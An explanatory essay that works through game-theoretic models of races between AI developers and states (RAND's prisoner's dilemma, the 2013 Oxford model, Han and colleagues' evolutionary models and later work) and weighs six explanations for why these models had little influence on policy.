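# Why game-theoretic models of an AI race had little influence on policy

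## What an AI race model is and what policy influence would mean

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which rival developers or states choose between speed and safety. Testing and securing an advanced AI system takes time and money, so a developer who expects a large reward for finishing first may skip some of that work, especially with a competitor close behind. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help work out when developers would do this and what might stop them. Three Oxford researchers published an early model of this kind in 2013, and a small literature followed. Governments have since made controls on computing power and the language of racing central to AI policy, but they seem to have drawn little on the models. There are at least six plausible reasons why.

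### The parts of a model

A formal race model has players, choices open to each, a payoff for every combination of choices, and a rule for predicting what the players will do. A compact example from RAND, an American policy research organisation, is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Its players are two countries, one of which is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that moves resources away from reducing risk. The first country to develop AGI receives a payoff A and the other receives B, so A − B is the first-mover advantage. If both choose the same pace, they have an even chance of being first. If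 only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from misuse of the technology, loss of control over it, or conflict between great powers.

An AI race model predicts that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. This is a prediction about self-interested players rather than a recommendation, and it is only as accurate as the payoffs the model assumes.

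Speeches and public statements about an AI race leave most of this out. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Their race reasoning may well be right, but it includes no payoffs, so nobody can use it to work out how dangerous AI would have to be for restraint to be the better choice.

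Writing out a payoff table makes it harder to overlook a possible outcome. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reprinted part of a 1903 British army memo about rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo's author considered three cases (Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, both build) and favoured building, but omitted the case in which neither side built. Jervis pointed out that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

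An AI race model can work without exact numbers. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the pro-racing view as a payoff table to dispute it, and told readers to put little weight on anything but the ranking of the payoffs.

### Two games and two kinds of agreement

Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.25 and the shared cost c is 1. (These numbers are invented.) The RAND formulas then give the expected payoffs below, with Country 1's first in each cell.

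| Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating whether Country 2 holds back (7 rather than 6) or accelerates (5 rather than 3). Country 2 faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and get 5, though each would get 6 if both held back. This game is a prisoner's dilemma because each side's best choice is to race whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

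Now raise c to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| Coordination game (c = 3) | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country that accelerates while the other holds back now gets 5, but it would get 6 by holding back too, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, because a country that holds back alone gets 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call a game with both equilibria a coordination game. When restraint is the better but riskier of the two, they also call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit.

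The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below the expected winnings that a country adds by accelerating alone, and a coordination game when c is above them. Those added winnings are (0.5 − x)(A − B), here 0.25 × 8 = 2. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes, because the full cost falls on both countries as soon as one accelerates. Once its rival has accelerated, a country that holds back avoids none of the cost and only hurts its chances in the race. Abraham and colleagues list this shared-cost assumption among those that later work could change.

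In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would break a promise of restraint even if it were certain that the other would keep it, so an agreement needs a penalty large enough to cancel the gain from cheating. In a coordination game, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. Each side needs assurance that the other will comply, which inspections or shared information can provide without any penalty.

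*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, calculates how high the probability of disaster, q, must be for mutual restraint to become stable. If nobody builds, each side gets zero. A side that builds alone wins a prize W if it keeps control of its AI and suffers a loss D if it does not. Building alone beats mutual restraint only while (1 − q)W is greater than qD, or equivalently while q is below W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two people who agree on every technical fact could still disagree about whether a treaty needs penalties, because they value the prize differently. One commenter on the post noted that a leader might count the prize as escaping death from ageing, which would push the threshold back up.

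Political scientists had argued over the distinction between coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas long before anyone applied it to AI. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating every problem of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, and showed that the two games have different implications for how stable and adaptable international institutions will be. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, thought that sorting issues into one game or the other misdescribes what leaders face. An arms treaty always has many possible versions, so states must first bargain over which one to adopt, which resembles a coordination game, and then enforce it, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

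Repetition also makes the two games less distinct. When a prisoner's dilemma goes on indefinitely, the threat of future retaliation can keep both sides restrained. Abraham and colleagues found this less dependable for AGI, because its arrival ends the game and could come in any round, so there may be no later round in which to retaliate. Retaliation also requires detecting a breach, so verification is useful in both games.

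Some race models order the payoffs differently. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn only 1, so there is no dilemma within a round. The dilemma appears over the whole race, because unsafe players also accumulate a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, which is less than 59 once the risk exceeds about 13%.

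### A short chronology

In *Racing to the precipice*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in October 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them (how bad a rival's success is for a team) can each raise the danger of an AI disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

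Several papers followed around 2019 and 2020, many of them without mathematics. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described safety as a collective action problem and named five things that make cooperation between companies more likely: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that shows restraint when its rival doesn't, small gains from exploiting a rival's restraint, and large shared losses if everyone defects. Jervis had given nearly the same list in 1978. The list consists of the four entries in a player's payoff table plus each side's expectation about the other.

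Between 2021 and 2023 the main focus shifted to regulating frontier models, the most capable systems of their day. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and governments held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Formal modelling continued less prominently. Abraham and colleagues cite work from 2021 on rewards and sanctions between competitors, from 2023 on the cost of compute (the computing power, mainly specialised chips, used to train and run AI systems), and from 2024 on what rivals know about each other.

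More models followed the RAND report of 2025. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues from self-interest for a moratorium on superintelligence. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (June 2026), also from RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage, and finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. The same month, the University of Chicago's policy school publicised a model of competing firms (UChicago Harris, 2026). That model, presented in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), has firms racing above a critical market size even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals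 stop, and when these firms cannot observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the MIT and Columbia economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but a cautious strategy they call "pacing" is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. The one-shot RAND model cannot produce the high-hazard result under its main assumptions, because mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium.

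### Direct use and conceptual use

Research can influence policy through direct use, when a result changes or justifies a particular decision, or through conceptual use, when it spreads an idea or a vocabulary without determining a decision. These terms follow the sociologist Carol Weiss's typology, as presented in the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), though Weiss called direct use "instrumental". She also identified tactical use, in which people use research to support or attack a proposal. In practice, this is hard to separate from honest justification.

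Policymakers rarely make direct use of any kind of research. The Council's clearest example of direct use is the formula that turns census results into seats in Congress. It also cites an estimate that evidence-based programmes received about $1.2 billion of the US government's $670 billion in non-military discretionary programme spending in fiscal 2011, less than 0.2%. Conaway, who has spent a career between research and policy, quotes Weiss's view that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". It would therefore be unsurprising if no government ever based a decision on an AI race model, but more surprising if the models had no conceptual use either.

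Good evidence of direct use would be a rule, an impact assessment or a decision memo that relies on a model's result, or testimony from someone involved that the result changed the decision. A footnote in a strategy document is much weaker evidence, since an official may have added it after the decision.

Conceptual use is harder to establish. The word "race" in a speech is almost no evidence of it, because scholars and politicians talked about arms races for decades before 2013. More distinctive ideas would be better evidence. If an official hesitated to make laboratories reveal their capabilities to each other for fear that this would make racing more dangerous, the idea would quite likely trace back to the Oxford report. An official who asked whether the problem was a stag hunt would at least have learned some game theory, though not necessarily from work on AI. There are already signs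 of this kind outside government. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published on the law and security site Just Security, argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Officials may have absorbed similar arguments without knowing where they came from. The Council doubts that users of research can sharply distinguish the ways they use it, so finding few documented uses would be weak evidence that the models had no effect.

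### Six explanations

The explanations are compatible with one another, and several may be true at once.

The models may have had little influence because nobody could measure their parameters. The RAND result depends on A, B, c and x, and there is no earlier AGI from which to estimate any of them. Calibration means setting a model's parameters from data so that its outputs are estimates and not only illustrations. Attempts at it can show how wide the uncertainty is, but not that the uncertainty deterred officials, and governments often act on quantities they measure badly.

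The models may have had little influence because their conclusions were obvious or fragile. Abraham and colleagues' main result, which they themselves call intuitive, is that countries are more likely to race when the benefits of winning exceed the perceived risks. A conclusion is fragile if a small change in assumptions reverses the advice, as moving c from 1 to 3 did above. Solving the models again under other assumptions would test for fragility, but it wouldn't show whether any policymaker read far enough to notice it.

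Officials may also prefer concrete policy tools, such as an export licence or a compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies). Surveys of officials are the most direct evidence on this, but people misremember their own habits or describe them too favourably, and a preference about research in general may not apply to game theory.

The researchers may also have left for applied policy work, putting their time and skill into that instead of improving and promoting the models. Publication and career records can show when they left but give little evidence of why, since they may have left because the models were having no effect. Their leaving could even have increased conceptual use of the models, if they carried the ideas into government.

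One rival explanation is political. Many of the models imply that both sides would gain from restraint, and a government set on beating China has little use for that conclusion. If this is right, officials should have welcomed the prisoner's dilemma, which makes racing look unavoidable, and ignored the stag hunt. Government documents can be used to check this, though they show only what officials chose to publish, not what they read and rejected.

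The other rival explanation is that security officials seldom use formal models on any subject. If so, AI race models had no less influence than other formal models, and their particular faults don't explain why they had so little. Root's example of the early nuclear era, when strategists took up game theory, is evidence against this. Comparison cases are the best test available, but they need care because the models people remember and write about are the ones that reached policymakers.

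## Two early models worked through

To use a race model, an official would have had to supply it with numbers. Two early examples show most clearly which numbers were needed and how much depended on them. One is the 2013 Oxford model, which the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. A group around The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University in England, released the other in 2019 and published it in a journal in 2020.

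### The Oxford model

In *Racing to the precipice*, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, and every team gets 0.

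Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At µ = 2, the gap in score between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team gains by abandoning safety. As µ approaches 0, skill hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the cut gains the team εes/µ. The cut also costs it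 ε/n, because it would have won with probability 1/n anyway and now has an extra ε chance of disaster when it does. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, this formula reaches 1 and the teams are completely safe.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's. More capable teams take more precautions and still end up with higher scores, so the most capable team always wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Because teams spend part of any extra capability on safety, their scores lie closer together than their capabilities do, and a small cut in safety overtakes more rivals. If safety rises with capability at the rate s′, setting the gain from a cut equal to its cost gives

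es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), so s = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1.

Finally, suppose that every team knows every capability. Only the gap ∆ between the best two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − ∆, so the most it can expect from winning is s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore take precautions up to the point where these are equal:

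s − ∆ = (1 − e)s, so s = ∆/e.

With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Two equally capable teams take no precautions.

The overall disaster risk is 1 minus the winner's safety, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have drawn.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average disaster risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
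| Own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| All capabilities | ∆/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

### How the advice on secrecy reverses

In a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero when the teams have no information, because µ is at least en (both equal 2). With private information, each team chooses s = x/2. The higher of two random capabilities averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the formula gives a risk of 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12.

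Halving both numbers leaves the risk at zero when teams have no information. With private information, each team chooses a safety level of s = x/1.5, where x is its capability. The better team's capability averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages only 4/9.

| Two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

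Requiring AI developers to reveal their capabilities to each other would raise the risk of disaster from 33% to 42% in the top row and lower it from 56% to 42% in the bottom row. The risks under no information and public information depend only on the ratio µ/e, which is 2 in both rows. The risk under private information depends on µ and e separately, so it can be higher or lower than the risk under public information. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information only when µ is below 5/3.

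To know which side of 5/3 they were on, officials would have had to compare the spread of skill among AI developers with the speed a developer gains by dropping every precaution, for a technology that nobody had built. They would also have needed a number for enmity. The zeros in the table are sensitive to that number, because both rows sit exactly at the limit µ = en. If enmity in the bottom row rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk with no information would rise from zero to one third. Regulators could not create the no-information case anyway, because they cannot make a team ignorant of its own capability.

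Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman knew that the ranking could reverse. They suggested encouraging teams to share more when µ and enmity are low, and to keep their knowledge secret when either is higher. A footnote added that secrecy can hinder building trust, so a policy of secrecy might itself raise enmity. The abstract of the 2016 version of *Racing to the precipice* makes its policy implications conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis". Some later models disagree on this point. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

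### What an official could have done with the other suggestions

The Oxford researchers also suggested encouraging teams to merge. In their model, with no information, e = 1 and µ = 2, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 60% to zero. A competition authority could act on this for companies under its jurisdiction, because it decides whether they may merge. But the model leaves out the other things the authority has to weigh, such as prices and the power of the companies that remain. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one reader concluded that "we should hope for a monopoly on AI". Yet mergers can also raise the risk in the model. With private information, e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is about 4.0% with five teams and about 4.7% with two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

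Another suggestion was to reduce enmity (e) by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, starting joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Diplomats could do all this, and many would have favoured it without a model. They might have wanted to use the model to estimate how much a given agreement would reduce the danger, but that would require knowing how much the agreement reduces e.

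Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, came closer to supplying this. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away a share τ of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race is then less bad for a team, because part of the winner's profit goes to causes that the losers also value. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d is how bad a team considers those donations, on the same scale as enmity. If developers pledge half of the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 1 to 0.56. With two teams, public information and µ = 2, this lowers the risk of disaster from 42% to 25%. In Bova and colleagues' version, the pledge binds only if every competitor signs, and they found that companies gain most from signing when competition is most dangerous. Someone could actually draft this policy, but d is unknown, and a company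 with enormous profits might be powerful enough to break its promise.

The remaining suggestion was to favour lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. A research funder could do this if it knew which lines those were. But the model takes µ as given and cannot be used to identify them, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought the technology itself largely determined µ.

These three suggestions can be useful as general directions without exact numbers, but none is surprising. *Racing to the precipice* itself describes the effects of skill, enmity and the number of teams as intuitive. Its one counterintuitive result concerns information, and there the choice between openness and secrecy depends on µ and e. This is fairly good evidence that the model's conclusions were either obvious or sensitive to its parameter values.

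Readers of *AI arms race* raised two further problems. Each team in the model picks one safety level and keeps it, whereas a real laboratory might become much more careful once its leaders believed their work could kill people. One reader thought this weakened the claim that teams become more dangerous by learning about their own capabilities. Another asked whether anything in the model was specific to AI. Armstrong admitted it could fit many problems but suspected AI fitted it more naturally than most.

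### The Han group's model

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when an AI race needs regulation at all. In its basic model, two developers compete in a race of W rounds, and each plays SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. The symbols c and s have new meanings here. Playing SAFE costs c and moves the developer forward at speed 1, while playing UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at a speed s greater than 1. A developer that always plays UNSAFE therefore finishes in W/s rounds.

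There are two kinds of reward. In each round the developers share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize B, which they split if they tie. There are also two dangers. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything in a disaster with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. In addition, in each round an unsafe developer is found out with probability f, in which case nobody uses its product and it earns nothing for that round. The payoffs to a developer in one round, before the prize and the disaster risk, are these:

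| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plays SAFE | b/2 − c | (1 − f)b/(s + 1) + fb − c |
| Plays UNSAFE | (1 − f)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − f²)b/2 |

Han and colleagues mostly used b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. With no chance of detection, a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.

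The developers in this model copy each other rather than working out a Nash equilibrium. In a population of 100, a developer compares its average payoff with another's, and the more the other earns relative to it, the more likely it is to switch to the other's strategy. At the imitation strength in the main examples, a developer earning 50 has a 73% chance of copying one earning 60. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The model calculates how likely that strategy is to take over the whole population, and uses these probabilities to work out how much of the time the population is safe or unsafe in the long run.

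When there are two strategies, the one that earns more against an opponent equally likely to use either is called "risk-dominant". It is more likely to take over from the other strategy than to be replaced by it.

### When a short race needs regulation

Suppose the prize, B, is 10,000 and safe developers need W = 100 rounds to win it. The prize is so large that the market benefit hardly matters. Two safe developers split the prize and get 50 each per round. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and get an expected 75(1 − p) each per round, where 1 − p is the probability of keeping the prize. An unsafe developer against a safe one takes the whole prize, worth an expected 150(1 − p) per round, and the safe one gets almost nothing.

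Safety is better for the developers as a group when 50 > 75(1 − p), or when p is above one third. Safety is risk-dominant when 50 + 0 > 150(1 − p) + 75(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.78. For any speed s, the thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

This gives three zones. When p is below 0.33, developers take risks and are better off for it, and Han and colleagues concluded that enforcing safety would suppress useful innovation. When p is above 0.78, developers tend to become safe without regulation. Between these thresholds, developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. The group recommended regulating for safety only in this middle zone.

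The middle zone contains both of the games that political scientists argue over. At p = 0.6, a developer facing a safe rival earns 60 by being unsafe and 50 by being safe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 30 by being unsafe and 0 by being safe, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once p is above two thirds, being unsafe against a safe rival no longer brings a gain, and the game becomes a stag hunt. But up to 0.78, a population of imitators still usually ends up unsafe. An official might therefore have to choose between penalties and mere assurance based on a small difference in p.

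The threat of retaliation doesn't help in a short race. The model was also tested with developers that start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. One safe round puts such a developer half a step behind an unsafe rival, and because both then move at the same speed, it never catches up, so the thresholds stay the same. Detection helps little either, since losing one round's market benefit is trivial compared with the prize. A regulator would have to affect the developers' speed. More competitors make matters worse. With five teams, the middle zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94, because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

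### When a long race needs less monitoring

When a race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers' earnings come almost entirely from the market benefit. Han and colleagues found that regulation could then do harm by making developers too careful. Suppose the chance of detection is 50% and p is 0.2. Two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1. But an unsafe developer earns only 0.96 against a safe one, while the safe one earns 1.8 because it takes the whole market whenever its rival is caught. In this reversed prisoner's dilemma, each developer does best by being safe whatever the other does, though both would earn more if both took risks. With no monitoring, two unsafe developers would earn 1.6 each. The group therefore recommended encouraging risk-taking in such cases, including by reducing monitoring.

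Part of the long-race result depends on an oddity in the payoffs. A developer that copies an unsafe rival is unsafe for almost the whole race, but its payoff includes no risk of disaster. With no detection, this makes copying so profitable that developers that start out safe prevail when p is between 0.25 and 0.5, even though everyone would earn more in that range by being unsafe. If copiers ran the same risk as the rivals they copy, this range would disappear.

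A more serious limitation for policy is that "social welfare" in the model means the average payoff to the developers. A variant in which a disaster also destroys the rival's earnings gives the same thresholds in a short race, but it still leaves out everyone who isn't competing. In a short race with p = 0.2, two unsafe developers earn 60 each per round and two safe ones earn 50, so regulation lowers social welfare by 10 in the model. If the harm to the public from a disaster were more than 50 per developer on the same scale, regulation would raise welfare instead. An official responsible for the public could not rely on the model's boundary for the "innovation zone".

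Han and colleagues called their model "directly useful for policy makers". They pointed out that regulators would need to know only whether a race will be short or long, not exactly when it will end. But regulators would also need p and s for a short race, and p and the chance of detection for a long one. In *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, published in The Conversation, members of the group wrote that there are "hundreds of 'AI races'" with different objectives, from digital marketing to military hardware. Each would need its own estimates. The group said they built a model partly because data was lacking, and they showed its results over wide ranges of p and s instead of estimating either. An earlier version of *To Regulate or Not* described a race for "AI supremacy", while the journal version calls it an "idealised AI race". Researchers have since tested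 versions of the game with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

### Incentives, networks and pledges

The group and its collaborators extended the model in ways that affect how much a regulator would have to know. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers slow down unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, though this also slows the safe developers somewhat. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both sides, safety becomes risk-dominant throughout the middle zone. But punishment that is effective and barely slows the punisher also discourages risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model.

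Rewards that speed up safe developers don't have this drawback, but they work less well in the middle zone unless they are large and speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. Safe developers that accept rewards without giving any always do better than those that give them, so givers stay rare. Han and colleagues recommended rewards when the level of risk is unknown, and punishment when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. An official could follow this advice with much less information than the basic model requires.

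In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to interact with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues placed developers on networks instead. A regular grid, in which everyone has four neighbours, made almost no difference. Networks in which a few developers have very many connections made unsafe behaviour much less common in short races and narrowed the range of conditions in which regulation is needed. The effect depended on well-connected developers earning more in total. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, the results were roughly the same as on the grid.

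They also made some developers always act safely, starting with the best connected. In a short race, a few of these developers moved much of the population towards safety and did little harm to innovation where the risk was low. In a long race, one in a thousand, placed at the best-connected point, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where the model favours risk-taking. This suggests that a regulator could start with the most influential companies, which doesn't require estimating p. The approach works in the model because developers imitate their successful neighbours, but a real competitor might instead overtake a company that had slowed down.

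Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that punishing developers only in the races that need it would require "knowing beforehand the risk as well as speed of development". This is difficult because data are lacking. They also cited the Collingridge dilemma, according to which people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then can hardly control it. In their alternative, two developers can promise each other to be safe. If either breaks the promise, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. Developers that refuse to promise can take risks without punishment, but safe developers can see the refusal and stop being safe as well.

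In simulations, these pledges reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle zone more than punishment alone did, and they avoided over-regulation where the risk was low. A regulator using them wouldn't need to estimate p or s, but somebody would still have to detect broken pledges and be able to slow the offender down.

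## How the conclusions change with the assumptions

The two early models produced some advice that needed no mathematics and some that reversed when a parameter changed. A critic could say that the sound conclusions of race models in general are obvious, and that the surprising ones depend on assumptions nobody can check. Later models make it possible to test this criticism, because several of them cover the same two questions: whether a race is safer when rivals know more about each other, and whether it is a prisoner's dilemma at all.

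### One intuitive result and its hidden conditions

The criticism that the results are obvious applies most strongly to Abraham and colleagues, because they call their own main result intuitive. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is larger than the shared cost c, and a coordination game if it is smaller.

If x = 0.3 and the first-mover advantage, A − B, is 100, a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 20. An adviser who put c at 15 would warn that any agreement without penalties will fail, because a country gains 5 by cheating, while one who put c at 25 would say that an agreement can hold, because a country loses 5 by cheating. The first adviser would also conclude that an agreement can hold if x rose to 0.36, or if the first-mover advantage fell to 70.

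Nobody needs a model to learn that countries race when winning looks worth the danger. The version in which countries choose again and again is less obvious. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and if either country accelerates, both do so from the next round on. As long as fast and slow development pay equally well until AGI arrives, the RAND condition for restraint reduces to

c > (chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B).

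If that chance is 10%, restraint holds whenever c is above 2, whereas in the single-choice game c had to be above 20. A country that cheats can profit from its head start for only one round, but it commits both sides to a race in which it will eventually lose c. An agreement is therefore possible when c is 15, which was too low in the single-choice game.

Another small change rules out restraint again. Suppose that fast development adds 2 to a country's payoff in every round before AGI arrives, whatever its rival does. With a 10% chance of arrival in each round, there are nine such rounds on average, so a country that holds back gives up 18 and does better by cheating.

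Abraham and colleagues list eleven assumptions or groups of assumptions that later work could change. One is that a second accelerating country adds no further risk. If the second country instead added another 25 to the shared cost, then at c = 15 each country would accelerate if its rival held back and hold back if its rival accelerated. This is the game of chicken, in which the stable outcomes have one country accelerating and the other holding back. The RAND appendix dismisses chicken as unrealistic for AGI, but that judgement depends on the original cost assumption.

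| Assumptions (x = 0.3, A − B = 100) | What happens to an agreement |
| --- | --- |
| One choice, c = 15 | Fails without penalties (prisoner's dilemma) |
| One choice, c = 25 | Can hold (coordination game) |
| Repeated choices, c = 15, 10% chance of AGI per round | Can hold |
| The same, but fast development earns 2 more per round | Fails |
| One choice, c = 15, a second racer adds 25 to the cost | One side races and the other yields (chicken) |

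### How openness can raise or lower the risk

In the 2013 Oxford model, the choice between openness and secrecy already depended on enmity and on how much skill mattered. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that it also depends on luck. They kept most of the Oxford structure, with two states as the players. But where the highest score always wins in the Oxford model, a state in theirs that is ahead by k wins with probability

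1/(1 + exp(−mk)).

The parameter m is called the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when m is 1, 86% when m is 6, and near certainty when m is 20.

Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close abandon safety to win. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted (µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9), openness is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. Closely matched states gain the most from cutting corners in a decisive race, so they restore precautions fastest as luck becomes more important. States that know only their own capability can't tell when a contest is close, so their behaviour changes more slowly.

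The reversal may matter less than it seems, because the Oxford formulas give almost the same risk for openness and secrecy at these values, about 49.5%. Those formulas are the limit of this model as m grows without bound.

Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness (m) is hard to quantify, and suggest inferring it from how confident the people in a race sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which Emery-Xu and colleagues read as a sign of low decisiveness. By 1942 the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily to build one first.

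They also matched four historical episodes to the model's predictions. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles but could not see its arsenal, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These episodes illustrate the predictions but don't test them, because they chose only one for each prediction and already knew how it had ended.

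Openness can also help a laggard catch up. In the Oxford model with public information, a closer race is always more dangerous, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) showed that a close race can be safer. In its model, two states learn about a technology in steps. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The technology is completely safe at the top step.

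A laggard in this model waits if its enmity is moderate or if its technology is too poor to win with. It starts taking risks once it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. But a laggard with high enmity and fairly good technology gambles by deploying early. If it then catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

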